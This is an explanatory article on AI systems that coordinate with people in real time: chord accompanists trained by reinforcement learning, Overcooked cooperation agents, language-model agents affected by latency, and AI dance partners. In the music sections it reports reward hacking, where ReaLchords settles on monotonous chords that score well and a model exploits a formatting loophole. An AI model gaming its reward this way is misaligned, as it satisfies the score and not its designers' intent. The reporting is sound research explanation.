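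Correcting toward a partner also requires knowing which notes belong together. In a tapping experiment each tap corresponds to a tone, and in the Haydn each note has a counterpart in the score. An improvising pianist may play off the beat, hold a note across it or leave it empty, so an asynchrony between the pianist's note and the machine's beat may be intentional. *Improvised Performance Following in Real Time for Automatic Accompaniment* (Jiang, Maezawa and Xia, 2025) addresses this with a program that estimates where each note falls in the rhythm, refines the estimate by fitting it to a regular grid, and uses the result to control the speed of the accompaniment. In the paper's experiments, the program tracked expressive piano playing better than the systems it was compared with, and it did not need a score. If such a program assigns a note to the wrong beat, however, even a perfect correction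 rule can shift the timing in the wrong direction. The mirror game has no beats to compare because its players move continuously.

The models that generate audio contain no explicit correction rule, so they can only learn to correct through training. The researchers trained and scored them on recordings, which have a correction strength of zero because they can't adjust to the model. In the linear model, the best machine for such a partner corrects almost all of the asynchrony on the next beat. If that machine played with a person whose correction strength was 0.5, their combined strength would be about 1.5. An asynchrony of 40 ms would then become −20, 10 and −5 ms over the next three beats, with the player who is ahead changing each time. Tests on recordings would not reveal this overcorrection.

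## Training an AI to adapt to a partner it has never met

Training on recordings causes problems with the choice of chords as well as their timing. The simplest method is imitation, in which a model is trained on thousands of finished songs to give a high probability to the chord that came next. During training, the model continues from the songwriter's earlier chords, but on stage it has to continue from its own while accompanying a stranger's melody.

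### Why imitation fails live

*RL-Duet* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2020) trained such a model on Bach chorales to add a second part to a melody as the melody arrives. When everything up to a given point was by Bach, the model predicted the next symbol correctly 83.75% of the time, though many of these symbols only mean "hold this note", so the task is easier than it sounds. When the model had to continue from its own notes, it tended to repeat the same pitch, and its output drifted further from Bach's style as a piece went on. This problem, called exposure bias, arose because the model had never practised recovering from a wrong note, and each mistake took it further from anything it had seen in training.

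A rough calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a model chooses a chord every sixteenth note and has a 2% chance of losing its way at each step. If it can never find its way back, the chance that it is still on track after four bars, or 64 steps, is $0.98^{64}$, about 27%. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of getting lost at each step and $r$ the chance of recovering once lost. In the long run, the model spends a share

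$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}$$

of its time lost. With $\varepsilon$ at 2% and $r$ at 20%, that share is 9%. A model that gets lost half as often but recovers with a chance of only 1% per step is lost half the time. Imitation lowers $\varepsilon$, but finished songs contain almost nothing from which a model could learn to raise $r$.

In the ReaLchords experiments of Wu and colleagues, an imitation-trained model did about as well as models with further training when it received eight beats of correct chords before taking over. It never reached that level when it had to start without those chords. When the melody jumped up six semitones at beat 17, the imitation model's harmony worsened and stayed bad, while the models with further training soon recovered. Across all the test melodies, the melody note belonged to the imitation model's chord 37% of the time, compared with 71% in the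 songs themselves.

### Practising on recorded melodies

The remedy is to let the model make its mistakes during training. Jiang and colleagues trained RL-Duet this way with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out choices and shifts toward those that earn more reward. Earlier music programs had based the reward on composition rules, which are hard to balance and sometimes contradict one another. RL-Duet's reward was instead the average rating from six neural networks trained on music. Some rated how well a note continued the machine's own part, and others rated how well it fitted the human's. Jiang and colleagues used several networks because a single one can give high scores to dull or unpleasant passages, which they call "fooling instances". Later rewards also counted toward a note's score, but their weight halved at each step, so a reward one beat (four steps) later counted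 a sixteenth as much.

In a listening test, 125 people compared pairs of eight-second excerpts, and 58.42% of their 2,000 votes favored RL-Duet over the imitation model. The preference was stronger among people who had studied an instrument. Nobody played live with the program. Its "human" part was a fixed line by Bach, and the first two bars of the machine's part were also Bach's, so the program never had to begin without existing music to continue.

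ReaLchords removed that head start and trained on 38,000 pairs of melodies and chords from popular songs instead of about 400 chorales.

1. The model first learns by imitation, which gives it a basic grasp of harmony.
2. It then plays chords to a melody from the dataset without seeing ahead.
3. When the melody ends, other networks score the whole performance.
4. An update makes the choices in high-scoring performances more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely.
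5. A penalty keeps the model close to a teacher, a second model that sees the full melody in advance.

The objective, in the form that Wu and colleagues used in their later work on adversarial training, is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\phi(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\gamma\sum_t\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

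Here $x$ is a melody from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the sequence of chords the model plays to it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many melodies and performances, and $R(x,y)$ is the score for a whole performance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's chord probabilities are from those of the teacher, $\phi$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many chords. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two terms count. ReaLchords had no entropy term. The main difference from imitation is that $y$ comes from $\pi_\theta$, so the model trains on the situations its own chords create.

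The score $R$ comes mainly from two kinds of network, which were trained on real songs without human ratings. One converts the melody and the chords into separate lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. It works best for judging overall harmony. The other reads both parts together and estimates the probability that they come from the same song. It is better for judging whether chords change at the right moments. Simple penalties discourage long silences, early endings and endless repetition. Networks that score a whole performance can penalize a brief mistake too heavily even when the model quickly corrects it, so a second version, ReaLchords-M, added networks that score shorter fragments.

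The model can't copy the teacher exactly, because the teacher's choices depend on notes that the model hasn't yet received, but it can still learn which chords are safe. Suppose the next note is equally likely to be an E or an A. If it will be an E, the teacher gives C major a probability of 60%, A minor 39% and F major 1%. If it will be an A, the teacher swaps the figures for C major and F major. A minor contains both notes, while each of the other chords contains only one. Imitation would reproduce the average, with 39% for A minor and 30.5% for each of the others, and the chord would clash with the note 30.5% of the time. The KL penalty is high when the model favors a chord that the teacher would almost never choose in one of the two cases. On its own, the penalty is smallest when the model gives A minor about 72% and the others about 14% each, which cuts clashes to about 14%.

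In the ReaLchords tests, adding the teacher raised the share of melody time in which the note belonged to the chord from 37% to 46%. ReaLchords reached 48%, and ReaLchords-M reached 54%. A model given the whole melody in advance scored 64%. Ten musicians then compared eight-second clips from four systems, giving 192 ratings. They preferred the other three systems to the one trained only by imitation, and they preferred both ReaLchords and ReaLchords-M to the system that added only the teacher. The difference between ReaLchords and ReaLchords-M was not statistically significant.

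Both versions often stayed silent for the first few beats, although nobody had programmed them to. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between the penalty for silence and the low reward for a bad guess. They point out that human improvisers also often wait a few bars when playing with someone unfamiliar.

### Why a good score can mean dull playing

ReaLchords tended to hold each chord for two or four beats, and its chord lengths varied much less than those in real songs. Wu and colleagues later identified this loss of variety as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

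For example, suppose a pianist plays C, E, G, C twice, and the reward is the share of notes that belong to the chord the model plays beneath them. Holding C major throughout scores 8 out of 8. Moving to A minor for the repeat is a common change that many listeners would welcome, but A minor (A, C, E) doesn't contain G, so the score drops to 7 out of 8. Reinforcement learning will therefore push the model toward holding C major.

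The actual reward is subtler than this, but it has the same weakness. Even a score of 7 out of 8 (87.5%) is well above the 71% in the songs that ReaLchords learned from. Songwriters regularly use notes outside the chord, so beyond some point a higher score makes the accompaniment less like what they write.

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against reward hacking. In chatbot training, it typically keeps the model close to its own pretrained version. That doesn't work here, because the pretrained version is the imitation model that gets lost, so ReaLchords stays close to the teacher instead. Wu and colleagues still found that variety collapsed in two systems with the penalty, one of which also had the entropy term.

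They did not isolate the reason, but the form of the penalty suggests two likely ones. First, the model incurs a penalty for playing chords the teacher would avoid, but almost none for dropping chords the teacher would use. In the example with E and A, a model could play A minor every time and incur only a moderate penalty. Second, the teacher rates each chord based on the chords the model has already played. After ten bars of C major, another bar of C major is a plausible continuation, so the penalty may stay small at every step of a monotonous performance.

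### Adding a judge of realism

Adversarial post-training adds a network that judges the chord sequence as a whole. This network, the discriminator, learns to tell chord sequences in real songs from those the model is currently producing. For each sequence $y$, it gives a probability $D(y)$ that the sequence is real, and the model receives an additional reward of

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big(1 - D(y)\big).$$

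This reward is near zero for an obvious fake, 0.69 when the discriminator assigns a 50% probability that the sequence is real, and 2.3 when it assigns 90%. The table below adds this reward to the one from the C E G C example, with made-up values for $D$.

| Chords for the two bars | Notes inside the chord | $D$ | Adversarial reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C major, C major | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.22 |
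| C major, A minor | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.79 |
| D flat major, A flat major | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.17 |

The change to A minor now gets the highest reward. The third row is a believable pair of chords that doesn't fit the melody. It scores badly because the discriminator takes only the chords as input, so only the original reward measures how well they fit the melody. Wu and colleagues also tried a discriminator that was given the melody as well, but both harmony and variety were lower. They suspect it memorised particular songs.

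The discriminator must not improve too quickly. If it identifies every sequence as fake, the rewards are all close to zero and don't show which of the model's attempts was better. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the model during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. After that, they updated it only when the average adversarial reward over the last three steps exceeded 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. The discriminator received 40 updates in the first 200 steps and 27 in the remaining 800.

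Other parts of the reward still mattered. Doubling the weight of the adversarial reward made the harmony worse, because the model then optimized more for realism than for fit with the melody. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the model exploited another loophole by producing sequences that did not follow the format for writing chords.

### Three tests of the accompanist

Wu and colleagues tested the models with recorded melodies, with a learned melody partner that could respond to the chords, and with 12 experienced musicians. Each cell in the table below gives the share of melody time spent on notes in the chord, followed by the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct chord patterns a model uses. Vendi scores are comparable only within a column.

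| | Recorded melodies | Melodies from an unseen collection | Learned melody partner | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 / 29.5 | 0.36 / 16.4 | 0.65 / 18.1 | 0.45 / 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.48 / 21.0 | 0.48 / 8.4 | 0.63 / 7.5 | 0.46 / 9.8 |
| New system without the discriminator | 0.48 / 20.8 | 0.45 / 8.0 | 0.54 / 5.7 | not tested |
| New system with the discriminator | 0.50 / 26.6 | 0.47 / 11.3 | 0.65 / 12.9 | 0.47 / 11.8 |
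| Chords in the original songs | 0.73 / 27.9 | 0.78 / 11.0 | – | – |

On recorded melodies, the discriminator restored most of the missing variety without hurting the harmony. This result held across three repeated training runs, with an average Vendi score of 25.5 for the adversarial model and 21.4 for ReaLchords. The small difference in harmony was within the variation between runs. On the unseen collection, the imitation model's Vendi score exceeds even that of the original songs, but its chords often clash with the melody, so the higher score is not an advantage.

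Each musician played with the imitation model, ReaLchords and the adversarial model, in varying order and without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, improvised with a key change halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The system fixed its chords four beats ahead. At the study's 80 beats per minute, this meant that none of the models could respond to a key change in less than three seconds.

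The musicians rated each model from 1 to 5 on how well its harmony matched their melody, how quickly it adapted, and how much control they felt. The adversarial model had the highest average on all three questions. It rated significantly higher than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and control, but not on harmony, and Wu and colleagues report no significant advantage over the imitation model on any question. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Repeating two chords limits what the musician can do, so the loss of felt control is a mild form of takeover by the model.

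The ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the discriminator. The adversarial model also had the entropy term and trained on two more collections of songs than ReaLchords did, and the musicians never played with a version that had those additions but no discriminator. In the simulations, that version was about as repetitive as ReaLchords, which suggests that the discriminator reduced the repetition.

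### The partner that did the adapting

The imitation model had the best harmony and the most variety of any system when it played with the learned melody partner, but the worst harmony when it played with the musicians. A researcher who tested only in simulation could have concluded that the extra training was unnecessary.

The reason is that Wu and colleagues trained the melody partner with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the chord models, but with the roles reversed, so it learned to fit its melody to whatever chords it received. Its notes fell inside the chord 65.4% of the time over recorded chords from real songs and 65.0% of the time over the imitation model's chords. The partner could evidently follow the imitation model's chords about as well as a songwriter's, and the imitation model never had to recover from clashes because its partner removed them.

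The share of notes inside the chord is the same whoever adjusted, so it can't show who did. The musicians were less accommodating than the simulated partner, and one of their tasks was to change key on purpose. Every model's harmony was worse with them, but the imitation model's fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.45.

### A kitchen full of strangers

Researchers working on cooperative games had run into the gap between simulated and human partners earlier. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* to study it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and deliver it for 20 points. The players choose their actions at the same time. The game has five kitchens that make cooperation hard in different ways, such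 as a layout where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither can finish a soup alone.

At the time, the usual way to train a strong game-playing program was self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself. This works in competitive games partly because an opponent's mistakes can only help, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a program acts as if its partner will make the best choice and picks the option that would then earn 8 points. If the partner chooses differently, they get 1. Copies of a program also settle on habits that a newcomer could not know. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept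 colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate human play, and then trained an agent to work with that network. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation network scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent and an agent trained within a small population of programs. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

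Its advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated human could not do. Their simulation therefore made the inflexible agents look worse than they were with people. In the music study, the very accommodating simulated partner made the inflexible model look better. A simulated partner can mislead in either direction, depending on whether it adapts less or more than people do.

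Simulated humans can also be too uniform. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares games played by imitation-trained models with the human games they were trained on. In three kitchens, the models did not reproduce all the ways people had divided the cooking and delivering. Ranking agents by how well they play with such models may therefore leave out the partners that would cause the most trouble.

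### Training with many kinds of partner

Since nobody can record every kind of player, most later work has generated varied partners instead. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a group of self-play agents separately so that they would develop different habits, and kept earlier versions of each to serve as less skilled partners. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained by self-play or alongside a model that imitated human players, and people strongly preferred it.

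Separately trained agents may still end up playing alike. The CoMeDi method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore searches for partners whose habits differ. Its agent was the only one in that study to score significantly above the average for people paired with an expert human, though the difference was barely significant ($p = 0.045$).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners by self-play across computer-generated kitchens and kept an early, middle and late version of each. They then trained a new agent with all of these versions, again in changing kitchens. The agent also had to predict the game's state one step later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's next move.

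Seventy-three people then played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored highest, and players rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way than the others. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of its five competitors had trained in them. Its practice partners were no more varied than the kind Strouse and colleagues used, and less varied than CoMeDi's, at least in the choices they made in identical situations. Its advantage therefore probably came largely from the changing kitchens and the prediction task.

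The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion and could take it to a near pot that needed two more onions or a farther pot that needed one. It tended to use the near pot with a skilled partner, who could add the last onion, and the farther pot with a weak partner, which got at least one soup started. Its internal state tracked human players' skill to some extent, since the people it treated as most skilled reported the most experience with the game.

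High scores in simulation still don't carry over fully to play with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes an agent that trained with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, then played 60-second games with 40 people. It generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience. A team's score can also fail to show who is adapting. In a study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI changed how they played and made a growing share of the deliveries from game to game, but team scores stayed about the same because the AI could do most of the work alone.

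### Partners that adapt back

A varied group of partners can still consist of partners that never change. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with partners that do change, using a version of *Overcooked* in which a team can cook any of three dishes but both players have to choose the same one without talking. Agents trained with partners that always cook the same dish succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners. When the partners adapted, the success rates of five existing designs fell to between 35% and 56%.

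Two adaptive agents trained together develop habits specific to each other. Pairs that had learned together succeeded every time with each other but only 18.75% of the time with new partners. Even agents that had settled on the same dish often failed when newly paired.

NestRL avoids this by training in stages. The first partners follow fixed rules, and each always cooks a particular dish. A second group learns to work out which dish a fixed partner is cooking and to join in. Biswas and colleagues then freeze the second group and train the final agent with it. These partners respond to the final agent during play, but they can't develop a private code with it during training. With new adaptive partners, the final agent succeeded 82% of the time. Training the five existing designs in the same way raised their success rates to between 68% and 92%, so the choice of practice partners mattered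 more than the design of the network.

Each group learned behaviour that suited its partners. The second group mostly waited to see what the fixed partners would do. Because the final agent trained with partners that wait, it usually chose a dish first and let them join in. If both agents wait, they can get stuck, as some existing designs did.

Twenty-five people then played with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest of the existing methods. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's success rate rose over the five games in a round, while PACE's stayed flat. Players also rated NestRL significantly more adaptive than PACE, but not significantly more proactive. No test with people has compared NestRL with the agent trained in changing kitchens, and their tasks differ too much to compare their scores.

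### Language models in real time

A large language model already has some general knowledge of how people cook and cooperate, so it might need less practice with partners. Its main problem is speed. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested language models playing *Overcooked* alone in real time. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters responded quickly but rarely did anything useful. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, often scored lower than much smaller models because they acted too late. A simple set of hand-written rules did better than all the models.

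DPT-Agent combines rules with a language model. The agent uses the rules to choose each action immediately, without waiting for the language model. Meanwhile, the language model analyzes the game so far, describes what the human seems to be trying to do, and rewrites the rules when it finds a better way to help. In games with people, DPT-Agent earned higher scores and player ratings than other language-model agents. This design suits a partner whose plans change over many seconds. It is less useful when plans change suddenly, because the agent follows the old rules until the language model has finished.

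Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model do the slow reasoning before the game. It writes a program of if–then rules that predict what the partner will do and then choose an action that fits. After each practice game, the language model reads a record of what went wrong and revises the rules responsible. The finished program runs without the language model, which cuts the delay during play by 97.1%. With AI partners, it scored higher than the earlier methods in most kitchens. In the kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, it came second or lower. People can read and correct the rules, which they can't do with an ordinary neural network, but the program can't write new ones during a game.

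Delay still matters, even with faster models. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests AI assistants that guide a simulated user through tasks such as cooking. When every assistant had the same fixed response time, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate in the cooking tasks, at 60.9%. With its real response time, its success rate fell to 33.1%, and Muse Glimmer, whose result hardly changed, took first place. All five frontier models accessed over the internet did worse once their actual delays counted, partly because their warnings came after the user had made the mistake. Someone who relies on a ranking that ignores delay can therefore choose the wrong partner for live work, as can someone who relies on a ranking based on an accommodating simulated partner.

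### What the music models have not practised

ReaLchords and the adversarial model were trained to follow recorded melodies, which are less responsive than any partner in these kitchens. A recorded melody doesn't change in response to the model's chords, whereas even a cook that always makes the same dish has to get around the other cook. Tests show that the music models can recover from their own mistakes and keep up with unfamiliar melodies, as they were trained to do. Their training did not include a pianist who adjusts to their last chord, or who repeats a phrase to draw them into a new key.

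NestRL's results suggest that this gap matters, since agents that did well with unchanging partners did much worse once the partners adapted. The size of the loss in music is unknown. It may be smaller than in the cooking task, where two cooks who choose different dishes deliver nothing, because a clashing chord lasts only a moment. Wu and colleagues leave training in which both players adapt to future work. Training a melody model and a chord model together from the start could produce the same private habits as in the cooking task, such as a melodic phrase that signals a key change to the training partner but means nothing to a pianist. Training in stages might avoid this. The melody partner that Wu and colleagues built for testing already responds to chords, so a frozen group of such partners could be used to train a new accompanist. Some of them would have to adapt less, because an accompanist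 whose partner always adjusts to its chords can earn a high harmony score without responding to the melody.

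## Responding to a dancer: what to copy and what to add

A dance partner can copy almost anything the other dancer does, whereas an AI that plays chords under a melody has to do more than copy it. When one dancer slowly raises an arm, the other can mirror the movement, vary it, contrast with it or hold still. Dancers make this choice constantly and rarely have time to think about it.

Mirroring is safe because a copy always relates to what the human just did and shows them that the AI is paying attention. But it gives them nothing new to work with, so a dancer who raises an arm gets the same idea back and has to come up with the next one too. Always doing the opposite has the same weakness, because an AI that crouches whenever the human rises is just as predictable. An AI that invents freely is less predictable, but the human can't tell whether their movements affect it. Holding still leaves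 the human room, but after a while they are dancing a solo while the AI watches.

Variation keeps some features of the partner's movement and changes others. A program that responds this way has to determine which features to keep and when to introduce new movement instead.

### How LuminAI answers a movement

LuminAI, the virtual dance partner from Georgia Tech, grew out of an installation called Viewpoints AI, which projected the AI's figure beside the human's shadow (Jacob, Coisne and colleagues, 2013, *Viewpoints AI*). The name comes from a theatre technique that breaks a performance down into qualities such as tempo, duration, shape and spatial relationship. In a second paper, also titled *Viewpoints AI*, Jacob, Zook and Magerko (2013) used a Kinect, a depth camera made for video games, to capture gestures and describe them in these terms. The program analysed the form of a movement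 in much more depth than its meaning, so it could respond to a wave as something quick and repeated without recognising it as a greeting.

*Exploring Collaborative Movement Improvisation Towards the Design of LuminAI* (Trajkova, Long and colleagues, 2024) explains how the later system works. Motion capture records the positions of the dancer's joints. Earlier versions cut this stream into gestures wherever the dancer paused or the rhythm shifted. LuminAI analyses the movement using Viewpoints and Laban Movement Analysis, a method of describing which body parts move, with what dynamics and along what path. It then transforms what it has observed or retrieves a movement from its memory. According to Georgia Tech's *You’ll Never Dance Alone with This Artificial Intelligence Project* (2016), the system was already storing dancers' movements for later sessions.

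LuminAI has nine ways of responding. The table shows how each might answer a slowly raised right arm.

| Response | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Mirroring | Raise the left arm at the same time, as a reflection would |
| Mimicry | Raise the right arm a moment later |
| Repetition | Raise the arm several times |
| Patterns | Repeat a whole sequence that includes the raised arm |
| Translation | Raise a leg slowly instead |
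| Transformation | Raise the arm quickly, or from a crouch |
| Augmentation | Raise the arm and add a turn of the head |
| Similarity or contrast | Reach upward with the whole body, or sink to the floor |
| Remembering | Perform a movement from an earlier session |

None of the nine response strategies is to hold still. The user, not the program, chooses a strategy from a drop-down menu. Other versions have automated part of that choice. *Reimagining Dance* (Vechtomova and Bos, 2025) cites one from 2020 that used measures of creativity to lead and follow. *Turn-Taking with Improvisational Co-Creative Agents* (Winston and Magerko) tested a version that took turns leading. The 11 people who tried it tended to notice the difference but had a worse experience.

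### What dancers do with each other

LuminAI's designers had tested it mainly on people who were not dancers. To learn what trained dancers do, Trajkova and colleagues studied 24 students at Kennesaw State University who had danced for 14 years on average. The students improvised in pairs, without the AI, for five to eight minutes in games that a dance professor had designed. They then discussed the experience in three groups of six and three groups of two. The researchers sorted the students' comments into themes and drew design recommendations from them.

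One group of six dancers rated how often they used each of LuminAI's nine responses. All six said they used similarity or contrast a lot, but only two said the same of mirroring. The ratings combine similarity and contrast into one category, so they don't show that dancers prefer contrast. The discussions are more informative. One dancer said a bad session felt like "two solos". Another said that when a partner simply follows, "it's harder to combine your different ideas".

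Even so, dancers often began by copying a partner's movement, or just its speed or jerkiness, to find out what it felt like, and then developed it. They also seem to have fallen back on copying when unsure. When the researchers asked pairs to pay attention to who was leading, every pair ended up mirroring, and many dancers said the instruction had made them overthink.

Dancers in the study tended to move on to a new idea after slowing down, pausing or noticing that they were repeating themselves. Trajkova and colleagues therefore propose that LuminAI should watch for these changes and respond by introducing a new motif instead of echoing the dancer. The choice between copying and adding would then depend on the state of the dance instead of a menu setting. This rule could misfire, since a dancer may also slow down because they are tired or want to stay with an idea.

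The students also disagreed about what a gesture was and did not think of their dancing as a series of separate gestures, which is how earlier versions of LuminAI divided movement. A program that waits for a pause to identify a gesture will respond late to a dancer who keeps moving. The team has since been reworking how LuminAI represents movement. In Georgia Tech's *Teaching AI to Collaborate, not Merely Create, Through Dance*, Trajkova describes the aim as following a "creative arc" over time instead of reacting only to the last movement.

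These findings come from what dancers from one university said about their own choices, and they often said that a movement "just happened". The professor who designed the games co-wrote the paper and had worked with most of the students before. The study is a good source of ideas for an AI partner, but it did not test whether a partner built on them would dance better.

### LuminAI in a dance class

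In *Bringing LuminAI to Life*, Kaur, Trajkova and colleagues (2025) put the system into a university improvisation course. In a preliminary study, four dancers and their instructor each tried it for 15 minutes. One complained that it would suddenly perform a movement very fast, regardless of the dancer's speed. The team added speed settings, a virtual floor and a smoother-looking figure. Ten dancers then used LuminAI over 13 class sessions, usually for about half an hour at a time. They kept diaries and finished with a public performance.

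This version used a depth camera and worked by call and response, with the dancer offering a movement and the avatar answering. Liu (2024), in *Interaction Design for Human-AI Choreography Co-creation*, classifies LuminAI differently, as a system in which both partners act at once and either can take the initiative. If the dancer stops to wait for an answer, the interaction isn't tightly coupled.

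The diaries contain evidence that the system was useful. Several students noticed their habits and tried movements they would not normally have chosen, including shapes that are impossible for a human body. One realised that she relied on turns and leg movements, and said LuminAI forced her to stay in one place. The sensor worked only within a limited area, which may have helped as much as the avatar's replies did. Confining dancers to a small square without the system might have had some of the same effect, but the study had no comparison class to test this.

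Trajkova, Knowlton and colleagues (2025), in *LuminAI*, give a less favourable account of what appears to be the same class. They describe the system as mirroring the dancers' own movement rather than supplying new material. "It didn't really push me in new directions," one student said. Students slowed down, simplified their movements and avoided floor work so that the camera could track them. One objected that the AI should cooperate with the dancer, not the other way round. As in the cooking games, people made the partnership work by adapting more than the AI did.

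The two papers are easier to reconcile if an altered copy can surprise a dancer without adding much to the dance. A glitch or an odd angle may give a dancer an idea, but the dancer has to turn it into an exchange. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the instructor found it hard to "identify cause and effect" between a dancer's movement and LuminAI's response. LuminAI thus had weaknesses of both copying and free invention, because its material came largely from the dancers, yet they often couldn't see how it was responding to them. Students' opinions improved over the semester, but the researchers were also improving the software, so the change can't be attributed to familiarity alone.

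### Copying slow movement and freeing fast detail

A diffusion model offers a more precise way to keep some of a partner's movement and replace the rest. *Generative human motion mimicking through feature extraction in denoising diffusion settings* (Okupnik, Schneider and Flouris, 2025) divides movement by speed. The model keeps the human's slow changes, such as the body turning or an arm rising, and generates the fast detail.

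While the model cleans up its starting noise, in 50 steps, the method repeatedly replaces the slow part of the unfinished dance with the slow part of the human's movement:

$$x \leftarrow L(r) + \big(x - L(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the model's unfinished movement, $r$ is the human's movement with a matching amount of noise, and $L$ is a filter that keeps only slow changes. The filter halves the number of frames and then fills the gaps with straight lines. The example below leaves out the noise and follows the height of one hand, in centimetres, over five frames. The model's draft is 50, 56, 50, 44, 50, so the hand moves slightly above and below a constant height.

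| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's hand | 10 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Slow part of the human's movement | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Fast part of the model's draft | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Result | 10 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 30 |

The AI's hand now rises with the human's but keeps its own flutter. To continue the dance, the method reuses the second half of each passage as the first half of the next, and the model generates the rest.

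A filter this gentle removes only changes that last a few frames at most, so most of the movement an audience would notice counts as slow. Much of the model's freedom must therefore come from a second setting, the interaction strength, which controls how long the replacement continues during the clean-up. Once the replacement stops, the model can alter the slow movement too.

Okupnik and colleagues trained the model on solo dances in seven genres and tested it on solos in three others. They measured how varied the generated dances were and how far they differed from real ones in the energy of their joint movements.

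| | Distance from real dances (lower is closer) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Real test dances | 9.55 | 6.57 |
| Model without a partner | 111.95 | 2.64 |
| Interaction strength 10 | 105.50 | 2.84 |
| Interaction strength 20 | 97.34 | 3.89 |
| Interaction strength 30 | 72.89 | 3.65 |
| Interaction strength 40 | 49.14 | 3.56 |

More copying brought the dances closer to real ones, as expected. It also increased their diversity at first, because the model produced little variety by itself and the test dancers supplied some. Diversity peaked at a copying strength of 20 and then fell slightly. The gain in diversity from copying may disappear once the model produces more varied movement by itself.

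These measurements don't show whether the AI responds well to its partner. The distance score compares whole collections of dances, so it would stay the same if each result were paired with the wrong dancer. Wu and colleagues tested music models by replacing the input with one from another clip, and a test like that would reveal more. Okupnik and colleagues show one sequence in which a stronger setting makes the body's orientation and arm swings follow the original more closely. However, the human partner was always a recorded solo, which couldn't react to the AI. Okupnik and colleagues did not test speed, and they leave real-time use to future work.

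### Generating the other half of a duet

Training on solos avoids the expense of recording duets, but solos don't show how one dancer responds to another. Models trained on duets learn this directly. In *Dyads*, Wang, Zerkowski and colleagues (2025) used four videos of contemporary duets, 41 minutes in all, and developed their model with the dancers who supplied the videos. One part of the network encodes the first dancer's movement, another encodes the second's, and a third encodes the relationship between them, including their distance apart. The model then generates the second dancer's movement frame by frame.

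As described, *Dyads* needs the first dancer's complete sequence and the opening of the second's before it starts, so it cannot partner someone who is still improvising. In the terms used for music models, it has positive future visibility, which lets the generated dancer prepare for a jump the human has not yet made. This is useful for a choreographer exploring possible duets.

Okupnik and colleagues credit the 2024 model Duolando with introducing the first large duet dataset. Duolando converts movement into a vocabulary of short units and predicts the next ones, as a language model predicts words. Two later models added a larger dataset, measures to stop bodies passing through each other, and a layered version of the movement vocabulary. Okupnik and colleagues compare the models' data and design, which does not show that any of the three can perform live.

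The case for solo data is that people may move differently when they know their partner is a machine. A duet model learns from humans responding to humans, so its input could then be unlike anything in its training data. But a solo model has no examples of a good response, so its designers have to supply the rule for what to copy. A duet dataset at least contains moments when one dancer contrasts with the other or waits. Neither *Dyads* nor the diffusion method has been tested with a dancer who can change course in response to it, so which kind of data works better remains unsettled.

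### Music that responds to the dancer

The copying problem changes when the AI responds in another medium. Vechtomova and Bos reversed the usual relationship between music and dance with a system that selects music to suit a dancer's movement. It does run live:

1. A webcam tracks the dancer's head, wrists and ankles.
2. The program draws their paths over 3.5 seconds as coloured curves and compresses the picture into a list of numbers.
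3. A network combines these numbers with those for the previous music clip and predicts what should come next.
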